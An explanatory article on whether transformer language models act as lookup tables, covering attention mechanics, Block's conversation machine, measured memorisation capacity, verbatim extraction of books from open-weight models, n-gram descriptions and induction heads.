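# Are neural networks lookup tables? Memorisation, interpolation and learned algorithms in transformers

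## What does it mean to call a neural network a lookup table?

A lookup table stores an answer for each input it contains and returns nothing for any other input. A printed multiplication table works this way. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. Current chatbots use a neural network design called the transformer. Because the numbers come from examples, people often describe these networks as enormous lookup tables, or as machines that only interpolate, which means predicting a new case from nearby known cases. Others reply that the networks have learned algorithms, which are procedures that compute an answer through intermediate steps and work for every input of a given kind.

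A network that works as a lookup table should fail on any input it has not stored, however well it did on others, while one that has learned an algorithm should also work on new inputs. But "it's just a lookup table" can mean several things, some much easier to refute than others, and telling them apart requires knowing something about what a transformer does.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer for text first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers have worked on such vectors since the 1980s. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests for machines, illustrates them with word2vec, a small model that Google researchers built in 2013. If you subtract word2vec's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and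 add the one for "woman", you get a point close to "queen". Nobody had trained the model to do such sums, but one direction in the space had come to stand for gender. An internal representation is a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input or the world, and a feature is a single direction or unit that responds to one recognisable property.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and each layer has two parts. The attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head computes a query vector q from the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v from each position it can read. It compares the query with each key by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, written q·k, so that a key resembling the query scores high. It then converts the scores into shares that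 add up to one:

share of position j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. In "Mary thanked John because she", a head working at "she" might give nearly its whole share to "Mary".

The other part, the MLP layer, processes each position separately through thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the vector by numbers of its own, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function that keeps the neuron's output near zero when the total is low. Otherwise, the neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its output, to the running result. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network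 again.

The weights are all the adjustable numbers in these steps, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. During training, the network reads a passage and predicts the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many repetitions over a huge body of text, training stops and the weights stay fixed. From then on, the network by itself has no access to the training text except for whatever the weights preserve of it.

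Some of what a neural network retains from training may be memorisation, which is information about particular training examples that does not help with other examples. Generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers measure it by testing the network on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training.

Attention resembles a lookup. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, compare it to an associative memory, which finds an item by its similarity to a query, whereas ordinary computer memory needs an exact address. The comparison is fair, but it can mislead because an attention head searches the network's current input text. The presence of this search step therefore doesn't show whether a trained network has saved its answers.

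Researchers use two main tools to find out what a network does between input and output. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activity. For example, to test whether a network that adds numbers keeps track of carrying, researchers record its activity on many sums, label each sum "carry" or "no carry", and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on sums it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information. The network might still not use it, so researchers also use a second tool, an intervention, in which they change the internal activity, for instance by replacing it with activity from a different sum, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. With enough interventions, they can sometimes trace a circuit, the set of network parts that together perform one task.

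### Three claims in the same words

In the stored-answer version of the lookup-table claim, which is the literal one, a network saves a whole answer for each whole input. Few researchers defend this version, but people often express something close to it in conversation. In *Virtual Machinations*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer reports that many people view language models as databases that answer queries from compressed world knowledge. He argues that the models can also work as programmable computers.

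On the similarity version, a network answers a new input by blending the answers of similar training examples. This version is far harder to dismiss because it allows for new outputs. A theorem about networks trained by small weight changes expresses it mathematically, and a later section examines that theorem. The stored-rule version credits the network with more than this, holding that it contains many small, narrow rules but no general method. A chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s worked entirely by such rules. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for ranked key words. A sentence with "father" in it drew one of the replies filed under "father", even if it also contained "everybody", which ranked lower. The program's two hundred lines of code produced replies to sentences that Weizenbaum had never seen, with no method for understanding them.

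The best-known sceptical phrase about language models, "stochastic parrots", fits none of the three versions exactly. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to the probabilities with which they combine, with no reference to meaning. This is closest to the stored-rule version, with each rule a probability for what may follow what. It differs from the stored-answer version because stitching produces sentences that nobody wrote. The paper also claims, as Salvaggio (2026) quotes it in a line-by-line reading, that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any picture of what the reader is thinking. Probes and interventions can investigate whether a network has a model of the world. However, Salvaggio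 takes the phrase about communicative intent to mean that the text is fluent but has no informed intention or accountability behind it, and that could remain true after almost any discovery about circuits.

Bender does not seem to have softened this view since 2021. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that in a later lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 ball. Taken at face value, this is a stronger claim than the 2021 description, since a system that had captured real regularities of language would be right more often than chance. Bender and a co-author, Margaret Mitchell, each published an update on the phrase in 2026, and Mitchell denied in her title that AI is a stochastic parrot.

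Chollet's position is closer to the similarity version and more specific about mechanism. In his 2023 essay, he describes a language model as "a continuous, interpolative kind of database". Its contents lie in a continuous space instead of in separate entries, so a user can also retrieve points between those that were stored, though some of the results are false. The database also holds millions of programs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the opening words act as a key that selects a program, and the poem and the poet's name are its inputs. Slightly different wording selects a neighbouring program with slightly different behaviour. Chollet presents this as only one of several mental models that a user might find helpful.

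A lookup table whose entries are programs is an odd sort of lookup table, though. If one of those programs were the ordinary method of adding numbers, the network would be retrieving an algorithm. What it means to call the network a lookup table then depends on how wide a range of inputs each program handles, which the comparison to a database leaves open.

Chollet still regards a model pretrained on large bodies of text as an interpolating database, but he gives more credit than he did in 2023 to systems built on top of such models that do extra work on each new problem. He writes in the abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that this pretraining has plateaued on true generalisation. In a 2026 interview with Fast Company Middle East, he said models were struggling with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, because they were "reliant on memorization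 and retrieval". But The Decoder reports that he also sees a shift in 2024 towards "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies itself while solving an unfamiliar task, and credits it with major progress. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the "refinement loop", which improves a program step by step for one task at a time, as the defining theme of the 2025 contest, where the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on the private puzzles.

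### The table that passes a conversation test

The extreme case of a lookup table is a machine with a response already chosen for every possible input, including the conversation so far. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised this case in 1956 as a difficulty for the test Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which an interrogator types questions to a computer and a person and must work out which is which. Jack Copeland quotes their objection in an introduction to Turing's paper. Such a machine could in principle pass the test by looking up each reply in a "dictionary", but few people would call that thinking.

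In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a conversation by lookup. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is finite, because English has finitely many typable words. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour ends. A variant stores the conversations as a tree, with one sensible reply to each thing the interrogator could type.

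Block's machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, but he wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had already thought of every joke it makes. He compares it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block is arguing against the idea that whether a machine is intelligent depends only on its behaviour, and not on what goes on inside it. He accepts that a machine equipped with general principles of learning and problem solving could have an intelligence of its own.

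A lookup table could have produced any finite record of good answers, whether from an hour's chat or a benchmark of ten thousand questions. A finite test of behaviour therefore cannot by itself show how a neural network produces its answers.

An obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block estimates its size by starting from an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, assuming arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowing a hundred sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the opponent is proposing a definition of intelligence and a definition has to hold in every possible case. Copeland replies that Turing never offered a definition. Turing claimed that in the actual world a machine that passes the test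 thinks, and a table that could exist only in a world very unlike ours is not a counterexample to that claim.

Copeland's reply is more useful here because trained networks are physical objects with a known number of weights. Good behaviour combined with a limit on storage can rule out a table that good behaviour alone cannot. Block anticipated this argument in answering Daniel Dennett, who had suggested amending the definition so that intelligence means giving sensible replies without an exponential explosion in the resources required. Block answered that this amendment already sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but this doesn't weaken the argument for neural networks, since the number of weights is a fact about the inside. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) raises a different objection, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour,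 not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. But that dispute is about what intelligence consists in, and both sides agree that the machine is a table.

Another objection is that the question is empty. A transformer has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and one could in principle list each of them beside its output. The same is true of any function on a finite set of inputs. In this sense every transformer is a lookup table, but so is a pocket calculator, and so is a human being over a limited time, if Block is right that an intelligent creature's senses could deliver only finitely many distinct signals. We therefore learn nothing about a transformer by calling it a lookup table in this way. Such a table records only which output goes with each input, so the lookup-table claim is worth testing only as a claim about how the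 machine gets from one to the other.

### Adding two-digit numbers

Addition illustrates the difference. A full table for adding two numbers from 00 to 99 needs one entry for each pair, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. The entry in the row for 47 and the column for 85 is their sum, 132.

The school method stores much less than the full table, only the 10 × 10 = 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. To add 47 and 85, you look up 7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1. You then look up 4 + 8 = 12, add the carried 1 to get 13, and write 13 in front of the 2. Both methods give the same answers on all 10,000 pairs, so you couldn't tell which one was used from a quiz limited to two-digit numbers.

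A full table for adding two three-digit numbers needs a million entries, and one for ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰, because each extra digit multiplies the size by a hundred. The school method uses the same hundred single-digit sums and the same carrying rule for numbers of any length, and needs only one more step for each extra column.

The school method itself contains a lookup table, which is why arguments about whether a network "looks things up" are often unproductive. Small tables combined in steps make an algorithm. The more important questions are whether the entries cover whole problems or reusable parts of problems, and whether something passes results from one lookup to the next, as the carry does. Poggio and Buchet describe a machine that endlessly reads from an associative memory and updates its own state with what it has read. They prove that, given enough time and memory, such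 a machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. They match the reading to attention and the updating to the MLP layer. The theorem establishes what this kind of machine could do with suitable memory contents. Poggio and Buchet also describe training as the programmer that writes those contents, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has learned a general procedure or a collection of special cases.

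### Four tests

One measure is how much a mechanism has to store compared with the number of cases it gets right. A lookup table can save some storage and still be a table. The full addition table for numbers of up to two digits has 10,000 entries, but since 47 + 85 equals 85 + 47, it can shrink to 5,050. The smaller table still grows about a hundredfold with every extra digit, so the growth in storage is more informative than the size at any one length.

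The most familiar test is success on held-out cases, and its strength depends on which cases the experimenter holds out. If 47 + 85 is missing from a table of two-digit sums, the table has no answer for it. A system that blends neighbours can still get it right by averaging 46 + 85 = 131 and 48 + 85 = 133. Good results on scattered held-out sums therefore rule out the stored-answer version but not the similarity version. Holding out all numbers above 99 is a stricter test. A weighted average of answers from the two-digit table cannot exceed 198, the largest of them, so a system that only averages cannot solve 470 + 850. However, failure on longer sums doesn't prove that a network only averages, because it might carry out a real addition procedure that handles only two columns.

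An algorithm also produces meaningful intermediate results. The school method produces a 2 and a carried 1 before it arrives at 132, whereas a full table produces neither. Researchers can use probes to look for such quantities inside a network. But a powerful enough probe could work out the carry itself from the two numbers, so researchers keep their probes simple and do not rely on probing alone.

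Intervening on a method's intermediate steps shows whether they affect the answer. If the carried 1 in 47 + 85 is changed to 0 and the input is left alone, the school method gives 122 instead of 132. The pattern of errors after damage also helps distinguish the methods. Changing one entry in the full table makes one answer wrong, whereas changing the entry for 7 + 5 in the school method makes 199 of the 10,000 answers wrong, because it affects every sum with a 7 above a 5 in either column. If a network uses a collection of narrow rules, like those researchers have found in the arithmetic of some language models, removing a rule should cause errors on the inputs it covers, unless overlapping rules compensate.

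## Could all the answers be stored in the weights?

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different sequences of twenty tokens. A table that gave a next token for each sequence would need about 16 bits per entry, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters holds about 5.4 billion bits, enough for about 340 million of the 10⁹⁴ entries.

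Nearly all of those 10⁹⁴ sequences are gibberish, but a table that left them out still wouldn't fit. When Block estimated the size of his conversation machine, he assumed that 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense. Storing one 16-bit answer for each would take about three million times as many bits as the model has. Even a table limited to the training text would be too big. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which works out to about one bit of storage for every 500 tokens.

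This argument is incomplete because it assumes the entries have nothing in common. When answers follow a pattern, a short description can replace a long list, as the school method of addition replaces a table of sums. The count therefore rules out the stored-answer version as a general account of language models, but not the similarity or stored-rule versions, which both produce many answers from each item they store.

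### Measuring capacity with random data

The figure of 3.6 bits is not obvious, since each parameter takes up 16 or 32 bits of computer memory. It is also hard to measure on ordinary text, because a model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" might have stored the answer or calculated it. Morris and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training models on random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences.

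Each training sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was a random pick from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, a token carries 11 bits of information and a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the same sequences with the model's help. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 11 bits if the model has learned nothing, 1 bit if it gives the right token a probability of one half, and almost nothing if it is nearly certain. The saving is the amount memorised:

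bits memorised = 704 × (number of sequences) − (sum of −log₂ p over all their tokens)

They repeated this with larger and larger sets of sequences. Models with enough capacity memorised the small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorised stopped rising, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

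These are lower bounds, because better training might let a model store more. The largest model in the random-data experiments had 20 million parameters, so the figure of 5.4 billion bits is an extrapolation to a model 75 times larger. A test on a model of that size, with 1.5 billion parameters, gives the figure some indirect support. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well someone could distinguish the model's training passages from other text by how well the model predicts each passage. They predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for training sets of three sizes, and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

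Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. It also cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, though the true capacity may be higher. These differences hardly matter here, because a lookup table would be millions of times too large to fit in the weights.

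Models trained on real text behave differently from models trained on random tokens once the data exceeds their capacity. Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates. As the training set approached capacity, the models got worse at predicting held-out text, but once it exceeded capacity they improved rapidly. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Morris and colleagues link it to grokking, the late jump in performance on held-out data. They mention that it may happen because a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to save space by sharing information between passages, and the shared information also helps it predict new text.

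They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether the models produced the rest exactly. Models with very small training sets always did. With larger sets, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate on passages the models had never seen. The passages that these models still completed were therefore ones they could produce without having stored them.

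### What models store word for word

That result came from text without duplicates. Ordinary training data contains many copies of famous passages, and some large models can reproduce far more than a passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies had used for training.

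The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted those next 50 tokens as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reach only 0.5% for the whole run. As a check, they ran Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every probability was at least a trillion times smaller than the threshold.

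Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, although it had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. The amount varied widely between books. Its memorised runs covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

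Longer prompts can also extract more memorised text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A model may therefore have stored text that it does not reproduce when given a short prompt.

In the most extreme test, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few letters of *Harry Potter*, and searched for the most probable continuation. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Their only other input was a new chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

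For such passages, the stored-answer version is close to the truth, because a particular run of words leads to one particular continuation. This is also consistent with the counting argument. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model of this size, Llama 3.1 70B can store about 250 billion bits. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits at eight bits per character, so the model could hold more than 100,000 books of that length even without compression. Lack of space alone can't explain why it memorised one novel and not another. Cooper and colleagues suspect that duplicates of popular books play a part, and they point to choices developers make in training, but the full reasons remain unclear.

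Larger models also memorise a text after fewer repetitions. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. They counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. By this measure, capacity was only about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, though it again grew in proportion to model size.

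The faster memorisation is puzzling, because extra capacity doesn't explain why a model should learn more from each presentation. Practice seems to be part of the explanation. Partway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. The attention heads had learned a reusable way to signal which string the model was reading, while the MLP layers stored the strings themselves. When the researchers combined the old MLP weights with the new attention weights, the model regained some of its recall of the original strings. So even pure memorisation can involve learning a general method for storing and retrieving information.

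### Tables of short word sequences

A model could also get by with a table of much shorter pieces. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. An n-gram model takes the last n − 1 words, finds every place where they occur in a body of text, and counts what came next:

probability of a word = (times those n − 1 words were followed by it) / (times those n − 1 words occurred)

An n-gram model is a real lookup table, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains its weakness. In practice n cannot exceed 4 or 5, because longer runs of words are too rare to count. Even a Google search for a reasonable sentence usually finds no exact match. But with a small n, the table loses context. To continue "London is the biggest city in", a 3-gram model uses only "city in", so it cannot take "London" into account.

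A transformer might still work like a large collection of such tables, which would fit the stored-rule version. Timothy Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well 378 n-gram rules could match a transformer's predictions. Each rule used up to the last seven tokens and could keep a token, drop it or treat it as a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows those exact words, and another counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". On held-out text, the best rule and the transformer had the same top prediction for 79% of tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. On Wikipedia the figure was 68%.

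These figures don't show that transformers are mostly n-gram tables, because the "best" rule was chosen afresh for every token as the one whose probabilities were closest to those the transformer had already produced. The figures are therefore close to an upper limit on how well these rules could predict the transformer, since they assume that someone knows which rule to use each time. A rule fixed in advance did much worse. It used the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurred in the training data, and it agreed with the transformer on only 57% of TinyStories tokens and 44% of Wikipedia tokens.

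With enough rules to choose from, some agreement is also guaranteed. If every word in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, one of those rules would match the transformer's top prediction every time. Nguyen recognised this problem and also compared the full probabilities. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the average distance between the best rule and the transformer on TinyStories fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the richer rules did describe the predictions better. Nguyen still calls them descriptions rather than explanations, because the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will apply. The transformers were also small, with 160 million parameters for TinyStories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia.

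In a newer study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used a single formula for all words instead of choosing a rule for each token. The formula predicts the log-probability a language model gives a word from how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. They fitted the formula separately for each model at each stage of training. Early in training, it accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. It then became less accurate, but after the earliest steps it always accounted for at least half of the variation, even in models with 12 billion parameters.

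Half is a lot for three crude quantities to explain, but the correlation cannot show that a model uses anything like a table of counts. Any good predictor of English will agree with word counts much of the time, because common continuations are often the right ones. The fit also fell most in the largest models, when they were already beating smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger models were using more complex cues.

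Longer contexts separate transformers from count tables more clearly. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compares many kinds of models on TinyStories with context windows of up to 32 tokens. Methods based on counts are hard to extend beyond a few words. The paper's own design, a trainable network that combines neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree, did about as well as the large transformers for windows of up to about 8 tokens, but deep transformers did better on longer ones. They must be getting useful information from long contexts that hardly ever recur word for word, which a table of exact matches can't do.

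Another way to test whether answers are stored is to ask for text that ordinary word statistics would make unlikely. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested five model configurations, including GPT-4o, on invented languages with unusual rules. The prompts described the languages but gave no example outputs. The models' answers generally shifted in the direction the instructions required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Results varied widely between models, and familiar wording still strongly influenced the answers. The exact matches are evidence against a table of familiar word sequences, but they don't show how the models produced them.

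### When the table would fit

Language has so many possible inputs that counting them gives evidence against a model having stored all the answers, but counting may not settle the question for a small task. For example, 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less. Each sum is one of 1,001 numbers and takes about 10 bits, so the whole table needs about 5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 1.4 million parameters could hold it. Even at half a bit per parameter, 10 million would be enough. Language models have billions, so one that gets every sum right could have stored them all.

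But a network with room for a table does not necessarily learn one. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division in a number system that wraps around at a prime number p, as a clock wraps around at 12. If p is 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 wraps around to 3. The researchers trained the networks on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half.

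Song and Ye first measured the capacity of these networks with random answers and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training half contains 6,328 problems. Storing their answers would take about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved both halves almost perfectly had slightly fewer parameters, which is some evidence against a lookup table. But somewhat larger networks, with more than enough estimated capacity to store every training answer, also solved the held-out problems without first going through a memorisation phase.

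Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and learning to divide. Larger networks memorise faster, and a delay between fitting the training problems and solving the held-out ones tends to appear at about the size where memorising random answers becomes as fast as learning to divide. Across ten primes, the sizes at which the two took equally long were in almost the same order as the sizes at which the delay began, but were typically about 48% higher. Between the size at which a network can first store all the training answers and the size at which memorising becomes faster, it can still learn something that works on new problems. To find out what it has learned, researchers have to examine its internal activity.

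## When is a transformer exactly a lookup table?

In the smallest transformers, you can read what the network has learned directly from its weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* for networks with zero, one and two attention layers. They left out the MLP layers, which they had made little progress in understanding. The zero-layer network is literally a lookup table, the one-layer network is almost one, and the two-layer network can do something that no such table can.

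### Tables of two and three tokens

With no attention layer, no information moves between positions, so the network predicts the next token from the current token alone. It replaces the current token b with a vector e_b and compares that with an output vector u_c for each possible next token c:

score of c after b = u_c · e_b

It then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that attention heads use for their shares. Computing this product for every pair of tokens gives a 2-gram table, with a row for each current token and a column for each next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. At best, such a network reproduces how often each token follows each other token in the training text, so the row for "Barack" has a high score under "Obama".

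One layer of attention adds a contribution from earlier tokens. Two more tables describe each head. The first comes from the query and key weights, and gives the attention score between the current token b and any earlier token a. The second comes from the value and output weights, and gives the effect that attending to a has on the score of each next token c. Leaving aside position and some rescaling steps, the whole network is

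score of c = pair[b, c] + Σ share(b, a) × effect[a, c]

where the sum runs over all heads and all tokens the head can read. Elhage and colleagues call each combination "a … b → c" a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can stand between a and b. One that they found was "Israel … K → nes", which makes sense once you know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Most of the heads in these models copied. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared, in places where those tokens were plausible.

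A head cannot store a separate number for each of the 50,000³, or about 10¹⁴, possible skip-trigrams. It computes these numbers from its two tables of pairs, which it also stores in compressed form. If a head's value vectors have 64 numbers, the 2.5 billion entries of its effect table come from 6.4 million numbers, 64 for each earlier token and 64 for each next token.

The compression causes errors that a true table would not make. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". If the share of attention is 0.5 in both cases and the effect on both words is +4, then "mind" and "bay" each gain 2 points after either "in" or "at". The head has therefore also learned "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A true table would have a separate entry for each of the four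 phrases and could raise two without changing the others. The table of pairs can partly correct the mistake by favouring "mind" after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models.

A one-layer network also differs from a table of skip-trigrams because each head's attention shares add up to one. If one earlier token attracts most of the attention, the others lose influence, so the effect of a skip-trigram depends on what else is in the text. For example, suppose each text contains "red" or "blue", then "circle" or "square", then a question mark. The next word is "yes" for a red circle or a blue square and "no" otherwise. Each colour and each shape leads to "yes" half the time, so no sum of separate skip-trigrams can get all four cases right, but two attention heads can. When "blue" is present, the first head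 attends almost entirely to it and adds nothing to the scores. When "blue" is absent, that head attends to the shape and adds "yes" for a circle or "no" for a square. The second head does the same with "red" and the opposite answers. So only the network with no attention layer is exactly a lookup table, although skip-trigrams may still describe much of what a one-layer network does.

The description also partly applies to a full transformer. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tested it on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that has MLP layers. They split each head's output into features and tried to predict from skip-gram rules when each feature would be active. One feature in the first layer, for example, mostly responded to "If … then". About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well,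 though the rules worked less well in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. They also found that tokens compete. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an "absence rule", in which a token suppresses the feature. In their example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" suggests "English", but Montreal counts against it.

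### What a second layer adds

A reader who sees "Florp Zandick opened the door. Inside stood Florp" would guess that "Zandick" comes next. For simplicity, this example treats each invented word as one token, although a real model would split it into familiar pieces and apply the same steps to those. The skip-trigram that gives the right answer is "Zandick … Florp → Zandick", and no training text could have supplied it. Adding such an entry for every possible pair of words would not help either. It would boost "opened", "door" and "Zandick" equally, because a skip-trigram does not record which word came straight after the first "Florp".

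A two-layer network can find the answer in three steps:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies that token's identity into a spare part of the current vector. The vector at "Zandick" now holds "Zandick" and also the mark "after Florp". The vector at "opened" holds the mark "after Zandick", and so on.
2. At the final "Florp", a head in the second layer makes its query from the current token and its keys from the marks. Only the mark at "Zandick" matches. If the scaled score is 8 there and 0 at the other eight tokens, "Zandick" gets a share of e⁸/(e⁸ + 8), or about 99.7%.
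3. The value at that position carries the token's own identity, so the head raises the score of "Zandick".

Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. Together the two heads carry out the rule "A B … A → B" for any tokens A and B. The mark passes the result of the first head's lookup to the second head.

To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer network a string of random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help with such a string, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They described the network as "much more like a computer program running an algorithm" than the one-layer tables. They later found that a software bug had hidden some connections between the network's heads. Two of the induction heads also used information from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the three steps above are the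 minimal version of the mechanism.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can follow this rule on long texts only if the network is very large. For example, a sequence might contain 500 pairs, each a marker followed by a random bit, and end with a question mark. If one marker is also a question mark and the rest are zeros, the correct answer is the bit after that marker. In a one-layer network, a bit's contribution at the final position depends on its value, its position and the final token, but not on the marker before it. The bits' combined contribution is therefore the same wherever the earlier question mark appears. Any of the 500 bits could be the answer, so that contribution has to carry information about all of them.

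The product of the number of heads, the length of the vectors and the bits of precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the length of the text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the next symbol depends on several preceding ones.

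These results show what a network can do, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, investigated what networks learn in practice. They studied 34 transformers of different sizes during training. To gauge how well each model used context, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage, measured as a difference in the penalty −log p, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means giving the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, but they improved too when the researchers let each key mix in the previous token's key.

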